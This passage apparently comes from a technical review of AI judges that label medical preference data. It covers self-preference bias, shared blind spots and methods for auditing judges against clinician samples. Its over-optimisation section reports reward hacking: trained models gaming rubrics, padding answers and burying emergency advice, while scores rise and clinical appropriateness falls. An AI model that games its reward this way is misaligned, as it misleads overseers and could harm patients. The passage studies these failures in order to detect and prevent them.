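Ansari and colleagues mainly studied whether judges favour their own answers. A judge that ranks its own answer first might be right, so they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

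GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer above a rival's 89.5% of the time. The figures imply that the other judges preferred its answer a little under half the time.

The measure can understate bias in a strong model. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but those judges already ranked them about second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them any higher.

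Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the same 200 questions. Removing the rubric left it at 1.26. The judges were therefore probably responding to something in the writing, such as its style or choice of content, rather than to the names. In the simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

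The three judges tested on GRAND-ROUNDS showed no consistent sign of self-preference, but Buckley and colleagues had them score answers against a rubric, and rubric scores may not reveal it. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points (out of 5) lower than the other judges did, possibly because it scores all answers strictly, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of rivals.

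Ansari and colleagues reported their results before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that each judge differs from the others but not which is right. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from clinicians in *CLR-voyance*, which compares GPT-5 with a small model they trained to advise on hospital patients. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the small model's answers in 85.6% of spine cases, and two family doctors preferred them in 48.0% of cases involving obesity. When GPT-5 judged the same comparison, it chose its own answer every time.

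A developer can avoid the most direct form of this bias by excluding a judge's own answers from the pairs it labels. UltraMedical did not do this, and GPT-4 judged its own answers. Answers from other models in the judge's family may need to be excluded too, since judges also favoured their family's answers by an average of 1.27 places. But that average includes the judge's own answers, so the family effect alone could be much smaller.

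### Shared blind spots and omissions

AI judges and trained models learn from much the same text, so they are likely to have some of the same gaps. If neither has learned about the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, the trained model will write answers that omit it and the judge won't mark them down. The label will then depend on something else, such as tone.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. That result implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the models' errors, using the formula for the effective number of raters.

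Stronger judges make fewer errors, but the errors may be of the same kinds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases from medical and scientific training in which a judge credited a criterion and three stronger models all rejected it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the different kinds occurred in almost the same proportions for both. In 36% of the cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not say. A judge that makes this second kind of error could credit "check with your pharmacist before combining medicines" as meeting a criterion about bleeding on warfarin. The study would have missed any mistake that the three stronger models shared with the judge.

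Medical training doesn't reliably make a model a good judge of medical answers. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 models to choose between two answers about a medical image and compared their choices with those of three general practitioners. Specialised medical models such as HuatuoGPT-Vision did little or no better than chance. Those models are now old, though, and images are harder to judge than text.

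DeLucia and colleagues found that judges are close to chance at noticing that an answer is incomplete, so shared gaps matter most for omissions. The physicians who assessed the model by Nagar and colleagues reported a version of the warfarin problem. When the model proposed new drugs, it sometimes failed to mention what the patient was already taking, which creates a real risk of drug interactions, particularly with opioids. Training with AI-written rubrics had not removed this fault, though the researchers don't report whether the model was better or worse at this before training. They suggest adding an explicit interaction check to the rubrics.

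Comparing an answer with a physician's version can introduce a different error. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had two models write discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays from the earlier notes. One model left out 67% of the facts that the physicians had included and the notes supported, and the other left out 57%. But 81% of the facts in the physicians' summaries had no identifiable support in those notes, perhaps often because they recorded decisions made at discharge. A judge that compares each summary with the physician's will count a missing fact as an omission whether or not the notes supported it. I infer that its labels could then favour a model that guesses the follow-up plan over one that keeps to the notes, but the study didn't train a model on such labels.

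### Local standards and patients' values

Some AI judges have one country's standards written into their instructions. Feng and colleagues told their judges "You are an expert US physician", and Ansari and colleagues used the same words. That was reasonable in both studies, because US physicians had asked the questions. Reusing the prompt to label questions from Kenya or Britain would cause systematic errors, because the available tests and usual drugs differ there.

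Leaving the country out of the prompt may not help, since the Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested already followed American guidance more often than international guidance. Both studies give reason to expect biased labels abroad, but neither measured how often a judge's choice changes when the prompt names a different country. A developer can at least see and change an explicit instruction.

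Standards also vary within a country. The surgeons who assessed Nagar and colleagues' model wanted exhaustive answers, and one described missing something as negligence. The family doctors objected to exhaustive tests because resources are limited. Each group had only two physicians, so the difference could be between individuals rather than specialties, but a judge that always rewards the longer list of tests favors what these surgeons wanted over what the family doctors wanted.

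Patients may disagree with both. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on a cancer case and a heart case, varying what the patient said they wanted, such as quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a 1-to-5 scale of treatment intensity. (Basu gives this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the reported index implies 13% to 27%.) With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice at 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0.

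A small shift isn't always wrong, since a wish for natural remedies shouldn't change the treatment of chest pain much. DeepSeek-R1 also moved in the expected direction every time, so not all models have this problem. The study is a small pilot, and the models rated the intensity of their own advice.

These models gave advice rather than labelling pairs. If judges behave the same way, they will tend to reward an answer for mentioning the patient's wishes, even when the recommendation ignores them. A judge biased towards intensive treatment would pick the more intensive answer for patients who want less. This second error would be hard to find in a test set whose questions leave out the patient's wishes.

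### Over-optimisation

Developers usually measure an AI judge's agreement with clinicians on answers written before training. Training then shifts the model towards answers the judge scores highly. Researchers call it over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving or begun to get worse.

Training favours the highest-scoring of several answers, so it tends to select answers that the judge has overrated. Each score reflects both the answer's quality and the judge's error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, error accounts for half of the winner's lead on average. As the model improves and its answers become more alike in quality, the share due to error grows. Over many rounds, random errors benefit different answers, but systematic errors keep rewarding the same trait.

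Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge whose scores were easily swayed by the opening words of a solution. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". They also cite a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's.

In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against rubrics with two different judges. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, while the score the judge gave kept rising. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter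 of its gain by step 450.

With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and HealthBench scores kept improving, so a better judge helped. But the three stronger models disagreed with themselves about whether training had improved whole answers, depending on whether they had the rubric. With it, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, and rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

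Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the marks were for including something, and under 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the marks. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

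| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up marks | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with the response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, marked in groups that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with a failure condition | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose by 5.5 points, but appropriateness fell by more than half. In one answer, advice to call the emergency number first appeared after 2,165 characters. The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever", and the response failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

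The researchers could detect the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. An answer that dropped its most important recommendation, such as a warning about bleeding, but mentioned a relevant blood test in passing would therefore score well above the unedited answer.

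Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up marks is part of the cause. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain some of the rest. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers 42% shorter did no better. The questions weren't the cause either, since a model trained to imitate written sample answers from the same collection scored 66.3 for appropriateness.

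Developers can delay the decline by refining rubrics with strong and varied answers. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), health models trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer. HealthBench scores mostly reflect coverage, so a rising score is weak reassurance by itself, and the gains that Lyu and colleagues reported for *ClinAlign* don't rule out a similar decline.

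### What clinicians prefer after training

AI judges supplied nearly all the scores in these medical experiments, including the ones that exposed the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked its results without a rubric, and its two judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Both judges favored the model before training, but they differed considerably on how much harm training had done. Only clinicians can settle that, and the two studies in which clinicians compared models at different stages of training had opposite results.

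*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained first on the records of infertility patients, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the treatment decisions in those records. Doctors compared the versions from before and after reinforcement learning on 100 cases without knowing which was which, alongside the original doctor's plan. They chose the earlier version 51.2% of the time, the later one 26.2% and the original plan 22.7%.

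The researchers call this an alignment paradox, but average accuracy on the automatic measures rose only from 76.7% to 77.1%. The doctors' average ratings were also close (4.17 against 4.08 for reasoning), and they found fewer invented facts in the later version. The doctors ranked the original plans last, but the reward treated those plans as correct, so the reinforcement step may have been pulling the model towards the decisions the doctors liked least. The study shows that a reward can diverge from clinicians' preferences, but it doesn't show that AI labels cause this, because no AI judge was involved.

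Nagar and colleagues used an AI judge that wrote a rubric for each case after seeing what happened later in the patient's hospital stay, then marked the model's answers against it. Surgeons preferred the trained model to the original in 89.5% of spine cases, and family doctors preferred it in 62.7% of obesity cases. The judge's scores also rose, from 75.3% to 84.9%. The AI scores and the clinicians' preferences therefore moved in the same direction, even though the trained model wrote long answers.

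Several things could explain the better outcome. The rubrics drew on what the care team did, which gave the judge information that neither it nor the trained model would otherwise have had. The researchers also blended the trained model with the original afterwards, which may have undone some of the damage from training. Finally, the surgeons valued exhaustive answers, which rubrics tend to encourage. The family doctors didn't, and they showed a much smaller preference.

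Neither study trained a second copy of the model on clinicians' labels. Lee and colleagues did compare models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels and found little difference, but they used everyday tasks and lay raters. For medical answers, we can still only infer whether a model trained on AI labels would be worse than one trained on the same number of labels from clinicians.

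## How to test AI labels against a small clinician sample

Few developers can afford to train a second model on clinicians' labels to see how much worse the AI labels were. Testing the AI labels before training on them costs less. This requires an audit set, which consists of preference pairs that clinicians have labelled and that stay out of training. A few hundred pairs are enough to identify a poor AI judge, but too few to establish that a judge never prefers a dangerous answer.

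### Defining the use and the harms

The developer should first write down what the labels will train and what harm a wrong label could cause. Many mistakes about tone may be harmless if the judge helps train a model to write appointment reminders, but even a few mistakes about drug interactions could hurt patients if it helps train a model to answer questions about medicines.

Clinicians can record this on a harm scale. Ren used four levels for the Zanzibar assistant's answers: safe, minor concern, potentially harmful and dangerous. A dangerous answer would harm someone who followed it as written. The grade depends on how an answer could cause harm, not on its tone, so the fluent warfarin answer would count as dangerous no matter how kind it sounds.

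The worst error in a preference label is then to prefer a dangerous answer to a safe one. Call that a dangerous label.

### Drawing pairs by risk

A random audit set would consist mostly of easy questions. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six publicly available health benchmarks. GPT-5.2 rated 72.7% of them as low-risk. Only 4.6% explicitly concerned someone over 65, and 0.39% involved suicidal thoughts. A random draw of 246 such questions would include, on average, 11 about people over 65 and one involving suicidal thoughts. A developer's own training pairs may have a different mix, but *ClinAlign* and UltraMedical also took their questions from public collections.

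The developer should therefore divide the training pairs by type of case, such as drug interactions, children's doses and possible emergencies, and include extra pairs from the dangerous types in the audit set. The developer should still choose part of the audit set at random, because a list of dangerous types includes only dangers that someone thought of.

When dangerous cases are overrepresented in the audit set, the raw average no longer reflects agreement across the training data. Suppose drug interactions make up 10% of the training pairs but half the audit set, and the AI judge matches clinicians on 60% of them and on 85% of everything else. Agreement across the audit set is 72.5%, but weighting each type of case by its share of the training data gives 82.5%. The developer needs to record those shares to calculate the weighted figure, although the 60% agreement on drug interactions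 is more important than either average.

Pairs should also come from many questions. If 246 pairs came from about 25 questions, and results within a question had a correlation of 0.2, the pairs would provide only as much information as 88 independent pairs.

Finally, the developer should tune the judge's prompt on pairs outside the clinician sample. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could replace human raters. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Some of that gain may be real, but picking the best of several results on the same items also favors prompts that scored well by chance.

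### How many pairs to label

To estimate a percentage $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about this many independent items:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For 80% agreement and a margin of 5 points, $n$ is $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025$, or 246.

| What the developer wants to know | Items clinicians must label |
|---|---|
| Agreement of about 80%, to within 10 points | 62 pairs |
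| Agreement of about 80%, to within 5 points | 246 pairs |
| Share of failures the judge misses, if about 60%, to within 10 points | 93 failures, or about 400 random criteria if 23% fail |
| Whether fewer than 1% of labels are dangerous | About 300 pairs, with no dangerous label among them |
| Whether fewer than 0.1% of labels are dangerous | About 3,000 pairs, with no dangerous label among them |

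The last two rows follow from a short calculation. If 1% of a judge's labels were dangerous, the chance of drawing 300 pairs without seeing one would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Finding no dangerous labels in 300 pairs therefore makes a rate well above 1% unlikely, but does not rule out a rate just below it. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 training pairs would contain about 1,000 dangerous labels.

A random sample shows little about how well the AI judge avoids dangerous answers, because most pairs don't require it to choose between a dangerous answer and a safe one. If only 5% of pairs do, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15. A judge that chose correctly in all 15 could still be wrong on up to 18% of such pairs overall. Sampling by risk is the only practical way to get enough of them.

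At five minutes per label and $130 an hour, having three clinicians each label the same 246 pairs takes about 62 hours in total and costs $8,000. Doing this separately for five types of case costs $40,000.

### Collecting the clinicians' labels

Each pair of responses needs ratings from at least three clinicians. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) explains that two raters can show only which of them the AI judge resembles more, because there is no group view to compare the judge with.

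The clinicians should work independently and see the answers in random order, without the AI label or the name of the model that wrote each one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study of product and film recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards that verdict and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

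The form should ask clinicians which answer is better and, separately, how harmful each answer could be. It should also let them record that both answers are acceptable, that neither is, or that they can't tell. Clinicians shouldn't use these options to avoid close decisions, since *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that turning moderate differences in quality into ties can hide real improvements. The form should also leave room for a short reason.

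Having each clinician relabel about 30 pairs a few weeks later is also worth the few hours' pay, because it shows how often they contradict themselves. If clinicians reverse a fifth of their own labels, the developer shouldn't expect an AI judge to match them 95% of the time.

### Fixing the consensus rule and the pass mark

The developer should set both before comparing the AI labels with the clinicians'. With three clinicians, a reasonable consensus rule is to treat a pair as settled if all three choose the same answer, or if two do and the third has no safety objection. If the third clinician calls their answer dangerous, someone should check the claim before the pair gets a label. A larger panel can use the RAND/UCLA disagreement rule.

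The pass mark for agreement should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. A judge that matches clinicians on 80% of 246 pairs has an interval of 75% to 85%, so its true agreement rate could be below 80%. To pass an 80% mark, it would need to match them on about 85% of the pairs.

No single agreement threshold suits every task. Two *ClinAlign* physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs, so most of the physicians would have fallen short of a threshold of 80% agreement with an individual physician. For ordinary quality, it makes more sense to compare the judge's agreement rate with another clinician's. For dangerous labels, the developer should base the threshold on how much harm is tolerable, even if some clinicians would also fail it.

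### What overall agreement hides

Suppose clinicians find that answers meet 77% of the criteria in a rubric, as physicians did in the data for the Zanzibar judge check. An AI judge gives the right mark on 95% of the criteria that answers meet and 40% of those they don't. Its overall agreement with the clinicians is

$$0.77 \times 0.95 + 0.23 \times 0.40 = 0.82$$

The judge marks 87% of criteria "met", so chance agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.41, which many researchers would call moderate. But in 1,000 criteria, the judge marks "met" on 138 (60%) of the 230 that the answers don't meet.

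Developers should always calculate the error rate separately for acceptable and unacceptable answers. For preference labels, the most useful error rate is how often the AI judge chose the dangerous answer in pairs where clinicians found one answer dangerous and the other safe.

### Correcting a rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula

The judge in this example would report that answers meet 87% of the criteria, when the clinicians' figure is 77%. If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it is possible to work backwards to the clinicians' figure. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the judge's "met" marks come from criteria that it correctly passes and failures that it misses:

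$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's "met" rate, $\theta$ is the clinicians' rate, $q_1$ is the judge's accuracy on met criteria and $q_0$ is its accuracy on unmet ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and also works for imperfect screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.87 + 0.40 - 1}{0.40 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.27}{0.35} = 0.77$$

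The correction recovers the clinicians' 77%. However, a real developer has only estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$, and dividing by 0.35 almost triples any error in the numerator. If those estimates came from 100 randomly chosen criteria, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about 17 points either way. Averaging the clinicians' marks on the same 100 criteria, without the judge, would give an uncertainty of about 8 points, so using a judge this weak makes the estimate worse.

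Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is worthwhile. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item, it must be right more than about 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the human labels alone. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of everyday users' preferences, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier test.

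The formula can also fail completely. In the study of recommendations, one catalogue had only three labels in the rarer class, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transactions that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover failures from a judge that never flags any.

The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't change individual labels. In the recommendation study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of them cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points even though 24 labels were wrong. A developer can use the correction to estimate how many answers in a dataset fail a safety criterion, but it doesn't make the labels any safer to train on.

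### Combining many AI labels with a few clinician labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to estimate a rate, and is usually the better choice when the judge is weak. It starts with the clinicians' average on the audit set, then uses the judge to check whether the audit set was typical. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a convenient form:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{a}_{\text{all}} - \bar{a}_{\text{audit}})$$

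Here $\bar{h}$ is the clinicians' average on the audit set, and $\bar{a}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{audit}}$ are the judge's averages on the whole dataset and on the audit set. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets.

Suppose clinicians mark 80% of the audit criteria as met, while the judge marks 89% of the same criteria as met and 87% across the whole dataset. The audit set therefore seems slightly easier than the whole dataset, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $80 + (87 - 89) = 78\%$. The judge is too lenient on both sets, but subtracting one of its rates from the other cancels the leniency. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the judge is biased, and that a good choice of $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

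How much clinician time this saves depends on the judge. With a very large number of AI labels and the best $\lambda$, 100 clinician marks in the example with the lenient judge would give about the same precision as 124 clinician marks alone. For preference pairs in random order, 100 clinician labels would be equivalent to about 119 if the judge matches clinicians on 70% of pairs, and about 278 if it matches them on 90%. When *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied PPI to 39,716 pairs of general chatbot answers, GPT-5.2 matched the human preference on 68%. A judge with that level of agreement would save little clinician time.

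According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of PPI assume that the developer chose the audit set at random or by another method that ignored earlier labels. A developer who keeps adding pairs on which the judge has just disagreed with a clinician breaks this assumption and needs a version of PPI designed for samples chosen this way.

Drawing the audit set by risk can bias the PPI estimate. Suppose the developer includes so many poor answers that clinicians mark only 50% of the audit criteria as met. The lenient judge would mark 77.5% of them as met. PPI with $\lambda = 1$ would then estimate the rate for the whole dataset as $50 + (87 - 77.5)$, or about 59%, which is 18 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 77%, because it uses the audit set only to measure the judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. Lee,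 Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

The correction assumes that the judge is as good at spotting failures in the audit set as in the rest of the data. This assumption can easily fail in medicine. For example, it won't hold if the failures in the audit set are obvious overdoses while those in the rest of the data are missing warnings. The safest approach is to sample at random within each type of case, make any correction within that type, and then combine the results according to each type's share of the training data.

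### Comparing the judge with a clinician

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test checks whether the judge is as good as another clinician by leaving out one clinician at a time. None of the methods above shows this.

Suppose Drs A, B and C have labelled 100 pairs. The developer sets Dr A aside and counts, for each pair, how many of the other two clinicians the AI judge matches and how many Dr A matches. If the judge does worse than Dr A on 20 pairs, better on 15 and equally well on 65, it is 5 percentage points behind. The judge passes against Dr A if a statistical test rules out a gap as large as a margin set beforehand. With a margin of 20 points, this result would pass ($p \approx 0.006$). The developer repeats the comparison for Drs B and C, adjusts for having run three tests, and accepts the judge if it passes against at least half of the clinicians.

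This is fairer than comparing the judge with a majority vote, because the judge and the clinician are both compared with the same two colleagues. Calderon et al. found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, partly because replacing experts saves more money. This reasoning gives the wrong result for medical labels because it allows the largest loss of quality where mistakes matter most. With a margin of 0.2 and several hundred pairs, a judge could do worse than each clinician on 25% of pairs, do better on only 10%, and still pass. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if researchers justify them, for example by how much harm mistakes would cause. A developer could use 0.1 for ordinary questions and a smaller margin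 for dangerous ones, and accept that many judges will fail. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of models such as GPT-4o, almost every judge failed with a margin below 0.05.

The test can also be distorted when one grade is much more common than the others. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, 89% of scores were a 5 out of 5, so a judge that always answered "5" would have tied with the humans on most items and passed. Randomizing the order of the answers prevents this for preference labels, but harm grades remain skewed because most answers are safe. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare grades more weight so that each grade counts equally.

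The test works best if the same clinicians label every pair, but busy clinicians may not be able to do that. Omar and colleagues' method does not need this. They take three human labels for each item, replace one with the AI label, and measure how much disagreement among the three labels rises. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items and accept the AI judge if they can be confident that disagreement has risen by no more than 10%. In simulations with 100 items, the method accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

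This test is meaningful only if the humans agree reasonably well with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend a human agreement score of at least 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa, because a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. The physicians in *ClinAlign* would meet that requirement, but those in the study by Feng and colleagues would not have met it when they rated how easy an answer was to verify (kappa 0.09).

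If only one specialist is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge matches that specialist more closely than less expert people do. A hospital with one paediatric cardiologist could compare the judge with three junior doctors. Passing would show that the judge is a better substitute for the cardiologist than a junior doctor is, but not that it is as good as the cardiologist.

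### Scoring pairs on which clinicians split

The easiest way to handle pairs on which clinicians disagree is to drop them, but this makes the AI judge look better than it is. In *ClinAlign*, dropping them would have removed 45% of the pairs, probably including most of the hard ones. Using the majority label keeps these pairs but treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. A clinician who slightly prefers answer B but would accept A could mark both. The developer decides in advance how many clinicians must accept an answer, then counts the judge as correct if it chooses any answer that meets that threshold. Unlike forced choices, these ratings distinguish pairs on which clinicians strongly disagree from pairs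 where they would accept either answer.

When Guerdan and colleagues compared five models for detecting toxic comments, the usual methods chose a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than the best choice under their approach. However, the original raters could not mark several options, so the researchers had to assume how many would have. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change.

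If the AI judge gives probabilities, the developer can compare them with the share of clinicians who prefer each response. Suppose two of three clinicians prefer response B. One judge gives B a 60% chance of being better, and another gives it 95%. Both match the majority, but the squared error is 0.004 for the first judge and 0.08 for the second. Three votes are only a rough guide to what all clinicians think, so this comparison is useful only when averaged over many pairs.

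Developers should report settled and split pairs separately, whichever method they use. A pair with a safety objection shouldn't count as split until someone has checked the objection.

### When clinicians are wrong

All of these comparisons reward a judge for agreeing with clinicians, even when the clinicians are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority answer. If two of three clinicians overlook the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, the ideal judge overlooks it too. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge and the humans share.

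This objection is serious, but it doesn't justify skipping the clinicians. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a judge's unusual label is an insight or a mistake. It is better to keep the clinicians and add checks that don't depend on a vote.

Guideline facts are the easiest known answers to add. Where a current local guideline settles the point, the developer can test both the judge and the clinicians against it. The alternative annotator test also works with known answers in place of other clinicians' opinions, and Calderon and colleagues set its margin to zero when the aim is to show that a model is better than people. It is important to count how many clinicians the judge beats instead of comparing averages. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the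 three people.

When the AI judge and the clinicians disagree, a pharmacist or another clinician can also look up the relevant facts without knowing which label came from the judge. They should check some of the agreements too, because errors that the judge and the clinicians share appear only there.

Planted errors test for dangers that are rare in real data. The developer takes a good answer and deletes the bleeding warning, multiplies a dose by ten or replaces a drug with one with a similar name. A clinician confirms that the change is harmful, and the judge should then prefer the original. The developer also needs harmless changes, such as extra bold text, which shouldn't affect the label. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes running a judge before and after a planted change, and twice on identical material, because some verdicts change by chance.

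*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) added 12 kinds of misleading feature, including extra length, to general-purpose material. These features swayed GPT-3.5-Turbo 35.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.2% of the time. Both models are old, and the material wasn't medical, so a developer would need to repeat the test with a current judge and clinical errors.

Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. A missing sentence is obvious when two answers are otherwise identical, but in real use the judge has to notice a missing warning when the answers differ in every line. Some planted errors should therefore go into the longer and more fluent of two independently written answers.

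Outcomes are the hardest check to obtain. They are most useful for questions that are answered later, such as whether a patient's chest pain turned out to be a heart attack. Bokov and colleagues used 300 cases with known diagnoses, so a developer could check whether a judge prefers the answer with the correct diagnosis. But a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the rest of the advice was sound. Bokov and colleagues also cite research on second opinions in which nobody could always tell which opinion was more accurate.

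### Deciding by type of case

The same judge can pass on one part of a task and fail on another. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, people had scored features of skin lesions in photographs. All the models that could read images passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who looked only at the combined result could have trusted those models to assess the shape of a possible melanoma.

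The results can also depend on whose ratings are used. Omar and colleagues tested judges on conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in every group. A medical developer could run the same check by specialty or country, since surgeons and family doctors may want different answers.

The developer should decide separately for each type of case whether to use the judge's labels. They might be good enough for questions about minor symptoms but not for drug interactions, in which case clinicians would have to label the drug-interaction pairs or the developer would leave them out of training. If the confidence interval for a type of case includes the pass mark, the judge hasn't passed, and the developer needs more clinician labels before using it for that type.

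Testing a judge on more types of case gives a bad judge more chances to pass by luck. If a judge is unfit for ten types of case and has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Calderon and colleagues recommend a statistical correction across all the tests.

A passing result applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of answer in the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing the measured error rates for a different model's answers assumes the judge makes the same errors on them. Because training changes the answers, the developer should also audit a fresh sample from the trained model.

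### What a dataset's publisher should report

Anyone who publishes AI-labelled medical preferences should give other developers enough detail to decide whether the labels suit their own use. Calderon and colleagues ask for the raters' expertise, training and instructions, their agreement with one another, and the reasons for the chosen margin. Rajkomar and colleagues want health benchmarks to describe the questions they contain, much as clinical trials describe their participants. A medical preference dataset needs both, along with some details specific to AI labels:

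- the judge's exact version and prompt, the date of labelling, and the guideline versions it used;
- the share of published labels that a clinician saw, and whether the clinician saw the AI label first;
- how the publisher chose the audit pairs, with each type's share of the audit set and of the full dataset;
- every clinician's label and reason, without names, including split votes and "can't tell";
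- the consensus rule, margin and pass marks, with the date on which the publisher fixed them;
- results for each type of case as counts and intervals, including the types that failed;
- results on planted errors, for the clinicians as well as the judge if both took the test.

Counts matter because percentages can hide how little evidence there is. A developer who reads that the judge agreed with physicians 90% of the time learns almost nothing about how it handles questions about warfarin. A more useful report might state that three pharmacists identified 80 pairs about drug interactions, each with one dangerous and one safe answer, and that the judge preferred the dangerous answer in 9 of them (11%, with an interval of 6% to 20%).

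## Where a small amount of clinician time does most good

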